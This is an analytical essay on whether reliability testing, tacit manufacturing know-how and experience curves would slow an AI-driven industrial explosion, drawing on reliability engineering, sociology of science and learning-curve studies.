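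Allowing more failures makes the test fairer but longer. With 14 failures allowed in 200,000 machine-hours, the company would still have 90 per cent confidence, and robots twice as good as required would pass nine times out of ten. The test would take 84 days with 100 robots, or just over eight days with 1,000. At Binder's price, 1,000 robots cost $30 million, which is small for an industry that makes millions of them. Tests for chance failures would therefore hardly slow an industrial explosion, and they would get quicker as the fleet grew.

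### Failures that come with age

Testing more robots at once does not help with wear in the same way as it does with chance failures. Suppose every gearbox breaks after 15,000 hours of work. A company runs 1,000 robots for a week and sees no failures in 168,000 machine-hours. The formula for chance failures would let it claim with 90 per cent confidence that the mean time between failures is above 70,000 hours, but every robot would stop within 21 months of continuous work.

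Real parts don't all fail at the same age, but the error can still be large. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a car fuel pump that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. About 30 per cent of the pumps fail within five years, but only about 1 per cent fail in the first six months. An engineer who assumed that the risk stayed at that early level would predict that 11 per cent fail within five years.

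A paper in the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) examines the mismatch between a test planned for a constant risk of failure and parts that age. It notes that testing more units at once has the important advantage of shortening the test in calendar time. This advantage is much smaller when the parts have to age before they fail.

### Making parts age faster

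Engineers can't always wait for parts to age. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) notes that a satellite maker may have only eight months to test components that have to work for 10 or 15 years. *Accelerated life testing* makes parts fail sooner, and engineers then calculate how long the parts would last in normal use.

The simplest way to shorten a life test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at eight loads a week. At 16 loads a day, it lasts about ten months. This works because a washing machine is usually idle. A robot that already works around the clock has no idle time to remove, so its makers would have to test it with heavier loads or more heat.

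The *acceleration factor* is the normal life of a part divided by its life in the test. For chemical damage that heat speeds up, engineers usually calculate the factor with the Arrhenius equation:

**acceleration factor = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]**

Temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. E is the *activation energy*, which measures how strongly the process responds to heat. In NIST's example, a part that normally works at 25°C goes into an oven at 125°C. If E is 0.5 electronvolts, E ÷ k is about 5,800, the difference between the two fractions is 0.00084, and the factor is 133. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, then represents 15 years at 25°C.

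If E is 1.0 instead, the factor is 17,597 and the same six weeks represent 2,000 years. E typically ranges from about 0.3 to 1.5, so engineers who guess it wrong can misjudge the lifespan by a factor of hundreds.

The equation is also less useful for robots than for the chips inside them. NIST says it works for chemical reactions and for atoms moving through a material, which cause many electronic failures, but mechanical fatigue needs other models. In one model for cracks in solder and other metals, doubling the temperature swing in each cycle cuts the number of cycles a part survives to about a quarter, a gain of about 4 compared with 133. Each kind of damage has its own acceleration factor, so the six weeks in the oven could represent 15 years of chemical ageing but only six weeks of wear on a bearing.

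### How accelerated tests mislead

Harsh conditions can also cause damage that would never happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current. None of the diodes failed during the test, so the engineers measured how quickly the diodes dimmed and projected when they would become too dim. At the highest temperature and current, a new failure process began. When the engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use.

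Companies can also waste effort fixing faults that only the harsh test causes, and Escobar and Meeker mention one costly redesign that did this. They also quote the reliability engineer Ralph Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but warned that "factors much larger than that tend to be figments of the imagination". Chipmakers routinely rely on larger factors, but they have decades of experience with how chips fail, and a maker of new robot hands would have no such record.

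A test can also miss a failure that does happen in use. In the 1980s General Electric designed a new refrigerator compressor with two parts made from powdered metal. To simulate five years of use, it ran about 600 compressors continuously for two months at high temperature and pressure. None failed, and GE began selling refrigerators with the new compressor in 1986. The first failure came after little more than a year. GE eventually replaced over a million compressors and took a charge of $450 million.

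According to later press accounts, a technician who took apart some of the test compressors had found signs of overheating and wear, but managers did not follow up. AI engineers might do better, since they could inspect every part of every test unit and measure damage long before anything broke. But if GE had doubled production every year, it would have installed even more faulty compressors before the first one failed.

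### How long tests take

The standard life test for a new chip runs for 1,000 hours at 125°C, usually on three batches of 77 parts, with no failures allowed. According to a NASA presentation on military chip standards, life tests under normal operating limits have to last long enough to get past early failures, known as "infant mortality". The presentation lists 45 parts as one standard sample size. If 5 per cent of a batch were bad, a sample of 45 would include at least one bad part about nine times in ten.

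Six weeks is short compared with the years it takes to build a chip plant. Even if every new factory had to wait six weeks for test results, Binder's doubling time with emergency hours would rise only from 10.5 months to 11.4. In practice, many tests could run during construction.

Car makers also require suppliers to show that their production lines work. Under the industry's Production Part Approval Process, a supplier normally runs the line for one to eight hours and makes at least 300 parts in a row. Showing that the design will survive years of heat, vibration and road salt takes longer, but a supplier making a proven part on a new line can often rely on earlier durability tests.

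Aircraft take much longer to test. Boeing began a fatigue test of the 787 airframe in 2010, bending it with hydraulic rams to imitate take-offs, turbulence and landings. The test simulated 165,000 flights, almost four times the plane's design life of 44,000, and took about five years at a rate of about 90 flights a day.

However, airlines started flying the 787 in 2011, when the test had barely begun. US rules let a new model enter service before its fatigue test is complete, as long as no plane makes more than half as many flights as the test airframe. A long test therefore does not have to delay production by the same amount.

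Robot makers could do something similar, but with a smaller margin. A robot that works around the clock ages almost as fast in service as it would in a realistic test, so the test robots could stay ahead of the fleet only by starting earlier. If they started six months earlier, the company would have that long to make replacements for a faulty gearbox before the first robots in service failed, although the gearbox would already be in the fleet.

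### Predicting failures early

Some tests can end early because the first signs of damage show how long a part will last. Batteries are the best-known example. Engineers normally charge and discharge a battery until it has lost a fifth of its capacity. In 2019, Kristen Severson and colleagues predicted the lives of lithium-ion cells from their first 100 cycles in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*. Their typical error was 9 per cent, for cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. A year later, Peter Attia and colleagues used early predictions to search through 224 ways of fast-charging a battery. The search took 16 days, whereas testing them all to the end would have taken more than 500.

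These predictions depend on data from earlier batteries. Severson's group trained its model on cells of one type that it had run until they wore out, and a new chemistry might fail differently. *Discovery Learning Accelerates Battery Design Evaluation* (2025), by Jiawei Zhang and colleagues, partly solves this problem. Their system learned from published data on small cylindrical cells and predicted the average life of large flat ones with an error of about 7 per cent. They estimate that it saves 98 per cent of the usual testing time.

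A 98 per cent saving would cut a two-year test to two weeks. If the same saving applied to gearboxes, bearings and furnace linings, most of the engineers' objection would disappear. But batteries are unusually easy to monitor, because engineers can infer much about their internal state from voltage and current. A crack in a shaft may be hard to detect until late in the shaft's life. The battery results also concern wear from use, while some damage, such as corrosion in a part kept outdoors, depends on how much time has passed.

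Simulation also saves time. Engineers already use it to calculate forces and temperatures and to reject bad designs before building them. For robots, it can also replace some practice on real hardware. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri et al., 2025) found that adding simulated examples to real ones improved robots' performance on real tasks by an average of 38 per cent. This is evidence that simulation can help a robot learn to handle objects, but not that it can predict how long the robot's fingers will last. A simulation includes only the kinds of damage that its programmers know about and have measured. To predict GE's problem, it would have needed good data on how powdered metal wears in a hot compressor.

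Self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments and machines carry them out, could collect such data faster. A group at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that its laboratory gathered at least ten times as much data as similar earlier systems. It did so by varying the chemicals continuously and measuring the reaction as it ran, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. This is a large gain for chemistry that takes seconds or minutes, but automation would do little to shorten a year-long creep test, because setting up the experiment and choosing the next one already take a tiny part of the time.

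### Copying known designs

Proponents can reply that an industrial explosion doesn't need new designs. Binder stresses that his estimate of yearly doubling assumes no research. The lathes, cranes and transformers in his calculation are existing designs that have been used for decades. Someone who builds another thousand has to check that each one meets the specification, but doesn't have to retest how long the design lasts. The robots are an exception, because no humanoids are old enough to show how long they last, but if they are cheap, even a working life of a year would hardly slow growth.

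A fast-growing economy also gains little from durable machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3: Going Faster* points out that an economy doubling about once a year grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. If an owner will replace a machine in two years, tests don't need to show that it lasts 20. With Evans's acceleration factor of 10, testing for a two-year life takes about ten weeks, compared with two years for a 20-year life.

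The growth formula gives the minimum life that capital would need. The calculation assumes that all capital, including buildings, works perfectly until a certain age and then fails completely. The table uses the output per unit of capital from Binder's emergency case.

| Age at which all capital fails | Doubling time if all output is reinvested | Doubling time if half is reinvested |
|---|---|---|
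| 8% yearly wear, for comparison | 10.5 months | 23 months |
| 3 years | 10.5 months | 3.7 years |
| 2 years | 13.5 months | stock shrinks |
| 1 year | stock shrinks | stock shrinks |

If the economy reinvests everything, capital that lasts exactly three years supports the same growth as capital that wears out at today's rates. Tests would then mainly have to rule out failures in the first two or three years. This is a strong reply to the objection, but much weaker if people consume half of output. It also does not apply to a dam or a nuclear reactor, whose failure would destroy much more than the structure itself.

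### Changing the designs

Binder's shorter doubling times rely more on changes to existing production. In Part 3, he estimates that an economy using only existing or historical technology could double in four to eight months. Some of the changes need very little testing. An industry without human workers can stop building offices, and this and similar savings raise his growth rate to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months.

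He also lets each industry use the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, since older methods often used more labour and less machinery. These methods are proven, though not with robots in place of the workers. With every change of this kind that he considers, the economy would double in less than five months.

Cheap, short-lived equipment would need the most testing. A crane designed to last three years is a new design, and its maker would have to show that it lasts three years and not six months. Binder says his limits on how far each type of equipment could be cheapened are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude, with no measured evidence behind them. He allows for some processes that nobody can hurry, such as concrete hardening and furnace linings curing. His delays cover construction, commissioning, production and transport, but not tests of how long equipment lasts.

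Binder himself expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, as AI systems come to outnumber people and invent better methods. Each new machine would then need testing, but factories can keep building the old one in the meantime, so the economy continues to grow at its previous rate. Testing therefore limits how quickly growth can speed up.

For example, suppose each new generation of equipment produces 20 per cent more per unit of capital, and engineers need test results from each generation before they can design the next. If each test takes six months, they complete four generations in two years. Starting from Binder's emergency case and ignoring construction delays, an economy equipped with the latest machines would then double in less than five months. If each test takes two years, they complete only one generation, and doubling would take almost nine months.

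AI engineers could test hundreds of designs at once and choose the best, which would make each generation a bigger improvement. They could also start on the next design before the tests ended, at the risk of repeating a mistake. Neither would help much if the crucial fault appeared only after a year and nobody had thought to look for it.

Calendar time matters most for the fastest scenarios. A commenter on Part 3 calculated that an economy of machines a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. The standard 1,000-hour chip test takes six weeks, so it would more than double before the first results came in. The machines would need to last only a few months, but nobody has tested whether they would by building an industry of them.

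It is largely unknown how much testing new technology would need. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely estimated how long it would take to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI could name only one public example, Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots might be able to double within weeks. It proposes choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating the time and resources needed. For an industrial explosion, such an estimate would have to include the number of long tests that must run one after another, because adding robots cannot shorten that sequence.

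## Whether AI can acquire shop-floor know-how

An industry that copies proven designs can skip most of the long tests, but it still has to know how to make what it copies. Drawings and manuals contain part of that knowledge. Engineers object that the rest is in the memory and manual skill of the people robots would replace.

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called this kind of know-how *tacit knowledge*, because "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Whether it cannot be formulated or merely has not been matters for AI, because if a machinist never wrote something down only because nobody asked, an AI may be able to learn it just by asking.

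### Hands, unwritten facts and teams

Some tacit knowledge is manual skill. A fitter tightening a small bolt can feel when the thread is about to strip, but couldn't tell an apprentice how much force that takes. Machines can sometimes learn skills that people can't explain. One of Polanyi's own examples of tacit knowledge was recognising a face among thousands, and computers now do that well, having learned from examples rather than written rules. A robot might learn to tighten the bolt in the same way, provided it can sense what the fitter feels. Video doesn't record that, which is why Brooks doubts that video is enough.

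Other tacit knowledge consists of plain facts that nobody recorded, often because nobody knew they mattered. The sociologist Harry Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Physicists building a certain laser from a circuit diagram would naturally put its big, heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. One more sentence in the instructions would have solved the problem, so an AI could use this kind of knowledge as soon as somebody noticed it.

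The hardest know-how to collect is spread across a team and its suppliers. Workers in a paint shop may know that one supplier's primer runs in damp weather, while the supplier knows which raw material causes this, and neither has told the other. A camera on one worker wouldn't record this combined knowledge. In a 2010 book reviewed by Taber (2013), Collins goes further, arguing that an important form of tacit knowledge is held by society as a whole and that machines can't draw on it as people do. AI systems that learn from much of what society has written have since weakened this argument, at least for knowledge that people express in words.

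### Know-how that travelled with people

The best-known evidence that know-how moves with people comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed attempts to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000. Somebody who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

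In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff in depth. He later visited five laboratories in North America that had passed on the technique. Several people had tried to use written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way, even with access to unpublished reports. The successful laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and people who changed jobs. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins adds that nobody succeeded by learning from a "middle man" either.

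Visits often failed too, because the people who had built working lasers didn't fully understand them. One builder had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One British group found this impossibly difficult, but a second filed the electrodes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked.

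This is strong evidence that early written instructions were inadequate, but weaker evidence that good ones were impossible. Physicists at the time were competing and deliberately withheld details. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always gave enough to prove the achievement, but never enough for others to repeat it. A later article did include scale drawings and part numbers, though an American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning to check the tolerances. An owner of many automated factories would have no reason to withhold details such as the position of a capacitor from its own factories.

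Physicists took much longer, 20 years, to repeat a measurement described in Collins (2001), *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. Russian physicists had measured how long sapphire goes on vibrating after someone strikes it, and Western laboratories did not repeat the result until 1999. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The case may overstate the likely delay for an industry trying to double every year, because few people were working on the measurement and no factory needed the result.

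Nuclear weapons are a better test of what a country can do when it is in a hurry. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the next generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes what happened when other countries tried to copy the first American design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description, but Soviet designers still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed. Britain also took longer than the Americans, and ended up with a noticeably different bomb.

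The Soviet delay in building an atomic bomb is hard to interpret because much of the work went into making plutonium in a country wrecked by war. The British case is more revealing, because Britain was slow even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. The American laboratory at Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. A handful of returning scientists could bring back only a small part of what those staff had learned.

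Chipmakers therefore move people in large numbers. TSMC sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to train in Taiwan, many for a year or more, and brought experienced staff from Taiwan to Arizona. There is no comparison plant that went without this exchange, so how much it helped is uncertain. But the exchange was expensive, and TSMC already had the complete written process, so it evidently didn't think the documents were enough.

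### Know-how that stayed in the plant

A study of a car factory suggests the opposite. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) used detailed records from a large car maker's assembly plant to find out where the plant's knowledge was stored. It measured learning by defects per car, which fell by about 70 per cent in the first two months of production.

When the plant added a second shift, the new shift's defect rate was close to the one the first shift had reached by then. If most of the new knowledge had stayed with the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with many defects and reduced them over time. Levitt and his colleagues conclude that the workers were important for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. The plant had systems for tracking defects and fixing their causes. If a worker discovers that a door seal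 slips because a clip is in the wrong place, and an engineer moves the clip, the next shift benefits even if no one tells them about the problem.

This is encouraging for AI, since a robot could benefit from the moved clip as easily as a person could. The second shift didn't need to repeat the first shift's two months of learning, but its workers already had ordinary human hands and judgement, so the study can't show how a robot without those abilities would have done.

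The laser and car plant examples conflict less than they seem to, because the plant has far more data to learn from. It makes the same product hundreds of times a day and counts the faults, so engineers can usually find the cause of a fault. Collins's physicists each had one or two lasers, which might work one day in five, and they could not tell which features mattered. An industry that builds many similar factories would have far more data than those laboratories, though perhaps not for the first factory of each kind.

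Intel's "copy exactly" rule, which forbids changes to a proven process until yields are high, is another way to handle the same problem. Engineers starting a new plant first compare its settings, such as temperature and gas flow, with those of the old plant. They then compare what each machine does to a test wafer, and finally the finished chips, looking for the cause of any mismatch. This method can reproduce details that matter even when nobody knows that they matter. A rule to copy everything would have put the laser's capacitor in the right place without anyone understanding inductance.

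The drawback is that a copier who doesn't know which details matter must copy all of them. A laboratory following this rule would have machined perfect electrodes even though a banister rail would have worked. Exact copying also sometimes fails. Collins mentions a British group that built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

### What firms forget

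Firms also lose know-how. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studies the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, which the company built 250 of between 1970 and 1984. The labour needed for each plane fell steeply at first, to 226,000 hours for plane 112, about a sixth of what the first plane took. The hours then rose again, reaching a second peak around plane 181, in March 1980.

Benkard finds support for two causes of the peak. One is that experience with earlier models was only partly useful for later ones, which included a version with a shorter fuselage. The other is forgetting, which erased about 4 per cent of the firm's experience a month. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, so Lockheed repeatedly laid off workers and had to train others. Under the union's seniority rules, a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they didn't know. Benkard also considers a three-month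 strike in 1977, but it came too long before the peak to explain it.

The evidence from wartime shipbuilding is less certain. According to kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Linda Argote and colleagues estimated in 1990 that shipyards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge a month, and the economist Peter Thompson later reduced this to 3 to 6 per cent. Over a year, a yard would lose at least 86 per cent of its knowledge at the higher rates and 31 to 52 per cent at the lower ones. Thompson says in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) that the true rate may well be zero.

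Thompson (1997) had also questioned how much the shipyards learned. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* examined records from Calship, one of the largest yards. As output per worker rose there, the yard added equipment and its ships became more likely to develop dangerous cracks. Some of the gain credited to know-how therefore came from extra equipment and rushed work.

Forgetting probably happens outside aircraft manufacturing too. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality improvements at 295 suppliers of a car maker, and finds that forgetting reduces the gains there as well. But it would matter much less in a fast-growing industry, because most of the industry's experience would be recent. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the work per plane by 20 per cent, the traditional figure for aircraft, and that 4 per cent of experience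 fades each month. Forgetting then makes each plane take two and a half times as much work as it otherwise would if output has long grown by 3 per cent a year, but only 19 per cent more if output has been doubling every year.

AI should reduce the loss of know-how during a slump. Its operator can store a trained system and restart it afterwards, whereas Lockheed's laid-off workers had found other jobs. Knowledge held by a supplier could still disappear if that supplier closed.

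### What AI had learned by late 2026

The clearest industrial result comes from process control, where the AI doesn't have to handle anything physically. In early 2022, the Japanese firms Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. Ordinary automatic controllers couldn't manage this column, so experienced operators had been using their judgement to adjust its valves by hand. The AI had practised on a simulation of the plant. Its success shows that a machine can take over at least some work that people do by feel, without them having to explain how they do it. But the plant already had measurements of the temperatures, levels and flows that mattered, and someone had to know the plant well enough to simulate it.

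For hand skills, the measured results come mainly from simpler work. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence published tests of a robot model that learns from demonstrations, then from human corrections, then from its own practice. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed and roughly halved their failures. These are the company's own figures, and making espresso is much simpler than scraping a machine bed flat. The improvement after the demonstrations still matters, because a robot that only imitated could never become better than its teacher.

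Machine shops are a harder test, and the evidence there comes mostly from vendors. *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn’t machines — it’s knowledge* (Saville, 2026) describes factories in which each expert has a private way of quoting for jobs, programming machines and avoiding scrap. Theo Saville runs CloudNC, which sells AI software that plans how a machine tool should cut a part. He says hundreds of American factories use it to speed up programming, but gives no figures for time saved or parts spoiled. He also says the software took ten years to build and may never be complete. Ten years is a long time to spend on one job in one kind of workshop, although most of that period predates the current generation of AI.

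Business reporters at CUNY, New York's city university, asked manufacturers about such products in April 2026. The general manager of a Florida company that makes boat anchors with four machinists said he saw no robots walking around his shop floor. Kyle Crum, who runs a precision-machining firm in Wisconsin, complained that developers often offer solutions to problems manufacturers don't have. Others were more hopeful. The shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls is working with Path Robotics, whose welding robots are supposed to adapt to differences between parts. The shipbuilder's representative hoped the robots would help with jobs that need "10,000 things done just once".

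Know-how matters most in one-off work of that kind, so it would be very useful to know what share of the robots' welds pass inspection. CUNY reports no measured results for the robots. The more ambitious ventures are further from having any. One of them, Foundational Industries, which *Fortune* covered in July 2026, wants AI to run an entire factory.

Some of the manufacturers' doubts are about price and would fade if robots became cheap. Their doubt about fit is harder to dismiss. On present evidence, AI can probably learn many tacit skills where it has good sensors and plenty of practice, but nobody has yet shown it taking over all the know-how of even one ordinary workshop.

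### Recording workers, and directing them

Proponents reply that AI could learn shop-floor know-how without waiting for people to write it down. Forethought suggests that workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could observe what they do and give each of them advice in real time. It could also use the data to improve how whole factories run. People would do the physical work while the AI learned the job, and robots would gradually take over as they improved.

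Forethought expects a sixfold gain from better-directed workers and better-run firms. Moving office workers into manual jobs would roughly double that, for a rounded total of about tenfold. The doubling requires know-how to transfer very easily, since an accountant taking instructions through an earpiece would have to become about as useful as a trained welder.

There is good evidence that AI can pass on experience, though it comes from office work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose firm introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, and it suggested them to everyone. Workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and novices gained roughly twice as much. The best workers gained little, as one would expect if the software was mostly spreading what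 they already did.

Saville tells a similar story about a warehouse. The technology chief of Ocado, a British online grocer, went to a terminal in a part of the building where he had never worked and was useful almost immediately by following its instructions. But a warehouse can be designed so that nobody needs much skill, whereas filing a surface flat takes a touch that a novice doesn't get from being told what to do.

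A recording also shows what people did, but not which parts mattered. In one laboratory, a TEA laser's success depended on the inductance of a transformer that everybody thought insignificant. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory spotted it only because of his earlier experience. Film of the builders at work would not have shown that the inductance mattered, and an AI trained on film of the group struggling with the electrodes would have learned to demand needless precision. To separate causes from habits, the AI has to compare many cases or change one thing at a time, which takes up production time.

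Workers may also not cooperate. One of the physicists told Collins that he always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". He was only protecting a research programme, and a machinist whose camera footage is used to train his replacement has a stronger reason to leave out his best tricks. Firms could pay for those tricks, and some workers would gladly sell, but the approach works better for a firm that starts while it still employs its experts than for one that has already let them go.

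### One robot's lesson, copied to all

The proponents' best reply is that software can be copied. Suppose it takes 200 hours of demonstration to teach one robot to fit a wiring harness, and the skill is then copied to 100,000 robots. The teaching time averages about seven seconds per robot. Training 100,000 people for 200 hours each would take 20 million hours.

Copying AI systems also removes the shortage of teachers. After the TEA laser became public, one of its inventors travelled 86,000 miles in a year because he was in such demand at conferences and lectures, and his development programme stopped for that whole year. If an AI system had built the laser, copies of it could have helped every laboratory at once.

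Robots can copy a skill from one another only once one of them has it. If a process is too new for any human expert to demonstrate, a robot has to discover it by trial and error. A larger fleet can try more things in parallel, but learning the skill the first time is still subject to the limits on physical testing.

Copied skills also have to work in conditions that differ from the original. Two grinding machines of the same model may vibrate differently, one steelworks may get scrap with more copper in it than another, and a glue that sets well in Arizona may not in Singapore. Skills do transfer between machines to some extent. In 2023 a group of more than 20 research institutions pooled data from 22 types of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the methods each laboratory had developed for its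 own robot. That is a large improvement, but the tasks were small tabletop ones in which a robot could try again after a failure, whereas a failure in a steelworks can ruin a batch of steel.

An automated industry could reduce the local learning each new plant needs by building its plants alike, as Intel does, and by buying machines and materials to tighter specifications. As it grew, it would also encounter more kinds of local problems, so fewer plants would face one the industry hadn't seen before. Expanding into worse ores and unfamiliar climates would increase the learning needed. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger, but local learning happens in all the new plants at the same time, and one slow plant does not hold up the others.

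### Relearning once, or at every plant

If AI has to learn each craft only once, that learning would delay the start of the industrial explosion. For example, if automating bearing production took two years, the explosion would be delayed by up to two years, but the later doubling time would not change. Each radically new process would cause a further, smaller delay.

If every plant has to learn for itself, each new one repeats the delay, which slows growth permanently. The table starts with Binder's emergency case and an average building lag of six months, which gives a doubling time of 14 months. It then counts the output a new plant loses while learning as extra lag. In the last column, the plant receives nine-tenths of the know-how as a copy and has to learn only the rest.

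| Full output lost if a plant learns everything itself | Doubling time if it does | Doubling time if nine-tenths is copied |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17 months | 14.5 months |
| 1 year | 20 months | 15 months |
| 2 years | 25 months | 15.5 months |

Even the worst of these cases comes nowhere near stopping growth, and fairly good copying removes most of the damage. Assuming that every plant loses two years of output is severe for a sawmill, but perhaps not for a leading-edge chip plant.

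If some essential skill stays with people, the time it takes to train them limits growth, as it does for any unautomated task. Suppose each new plant needs an experienced human crew for a year. If each crew trains one new crew in that time, the number of crews can double every year, as fast as the proponents expect industry to grow. If training takes three years, the crews and the plants that depend on them can double only every three years.

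## Whether doubling times shorten or lengthen as industry grows

Most of the estimates so far treat the doubling time as fixed once industry has the right mix of equipment. It would stay fixed only if production methods and natural resources stayed the same. Engineers usually get better at making things as they make more of them, which shortens the doubling time, but miners usually dig up the best ore first, which lengthens it.

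Forethought expects learning to win by a wide margin. It estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the cost of making a robot halves. At half the cost, the same resources produce twice as many robots, so the growth rate doubles. Suppose costs halve every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year. The doubling times in years then add up to

**1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + … = 6**

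On this schedule, any number of doublings takes no more than six years in total. The limit is two years if costs halve with every doubling, and ten years if they halve every five doublings. No industry can double forever, but the acceleration would matter long before growth stopped. A thousandfold expansion requires ten doublings, which would take ten years at a steady pace but less than five and a half on this schedule.

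### Experience curves

The argument relies on the *experience curve*, or Wright's law. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number built so far, doubled. As a formula,

**cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)**

where a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast costs fall. It takes 1/b doublings to halve the cost. If b is one-third, each doubling cuts the cost by 21 per cent, and three doublings halve it.

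Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several such laws on 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the early years of data and checked its forecasts against later data. Wright's law did best. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b for 51 products, and *From Sputnik to Starship* estimated it for the cost of launching a kilogram into space.

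| Product | Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 1.2 |
| Solar panels | 23% | 2.6 |
| Space launches | 21% | 2.9 |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 4.9 |
| Primary magnesium | 9% | 7.6 |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 14 |

The median product in Lafond and colleagues' list needs about 1.7 doublings, well within Forethought's range. But they chose only technologies that had improved significantly, and many are chemicals. The list contains no machine tools, cranes, steel or buildings, which an industrial explosion would need in huge quantities. Forethought's table shows up to ten doublings for some chemical and energy technologies, although the range in its summary ends at five.

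It is also unclear how much of the fall in costs comes from production. Nagy and his colleagues found that "Moore's law", in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year however much firms produce, predicted costs almost as well as Wright's law. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production of most goods has grown exponentially. If production and costs both change by a steady percentage each year, plotting them against each other gives what looks like an experience curve, even if neither affects the other. Cheaper goods also sell better, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production.

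Cumulative production of solar panels grew by about 37 per cent a year in Lafond's data, and their price halved about every 5.7 years. If cumulative production had doubled every year instead, Wright's law implies that the price would have halved every 2.6 years. Moore's law implies that halving would still have taken 5.7 years, by which time cumulative production would have grown about fiftyfold. The historical data fit both laws, so they are weak evidence about what happens when production grows much faster than before, as it would in an industrial explosion.

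Forethought also cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured cumulative research spending instead of production. For the economy as a whole, cumulative research has to double about three times to double productivity, so each doubling of productivity takes about eight times as much research as the last. The six-year schedule already allows for this, but it assumes that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. If research spending stopped growing, each halving of costs would take about eight times as long as the one before. AI could keep research growing as fast as the number of robots, or faster, though some research would still have to wait for physical tests.

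### From doubling in a year to doubling in hours

Forethought extends the curve to see how short doublings could become before the Earth runs out of energy for robots. If 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered humanoids using 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them. Fewer than 100,000 have been built, which leaves room for a billionfold increase. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, that increase would shorten it from one year to about nine hours. If it halved after every five, it would fall to about six days.

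Forethought treats these results as support for a more cautious bound of days or weeks, which it bases on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in about a day, and rat populations in about six weeks. But animals eat ready-made organic compounds, while industry has to smelt ore. Tom Davidson has replied that plants make their own food and still multiply fast. Duckweed can double in a day or two, but it gets its materials from air and water, so it is only a loose guide to how fast a steelworks could copy itself.

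The calculation's main weakness is its starting point. Humanoids start from almost nothing, but steelworks, machine tools and buildings already exist in vast numbers and would also have to multiply. Forethought itself says elsewhere in the note that world energy use could grow by three to four orders of magnitude. If energy use rises in line with the size of industry, industry can grow between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold, not a billionfold. Applying the same experience curves to that range gives a final doubling time of two to five weeks at three doublings per halving, and two to three months at five. (This is a rough recalculation, not Forethought's own estimate. Machines that needed less energy would leave room for more growth.)

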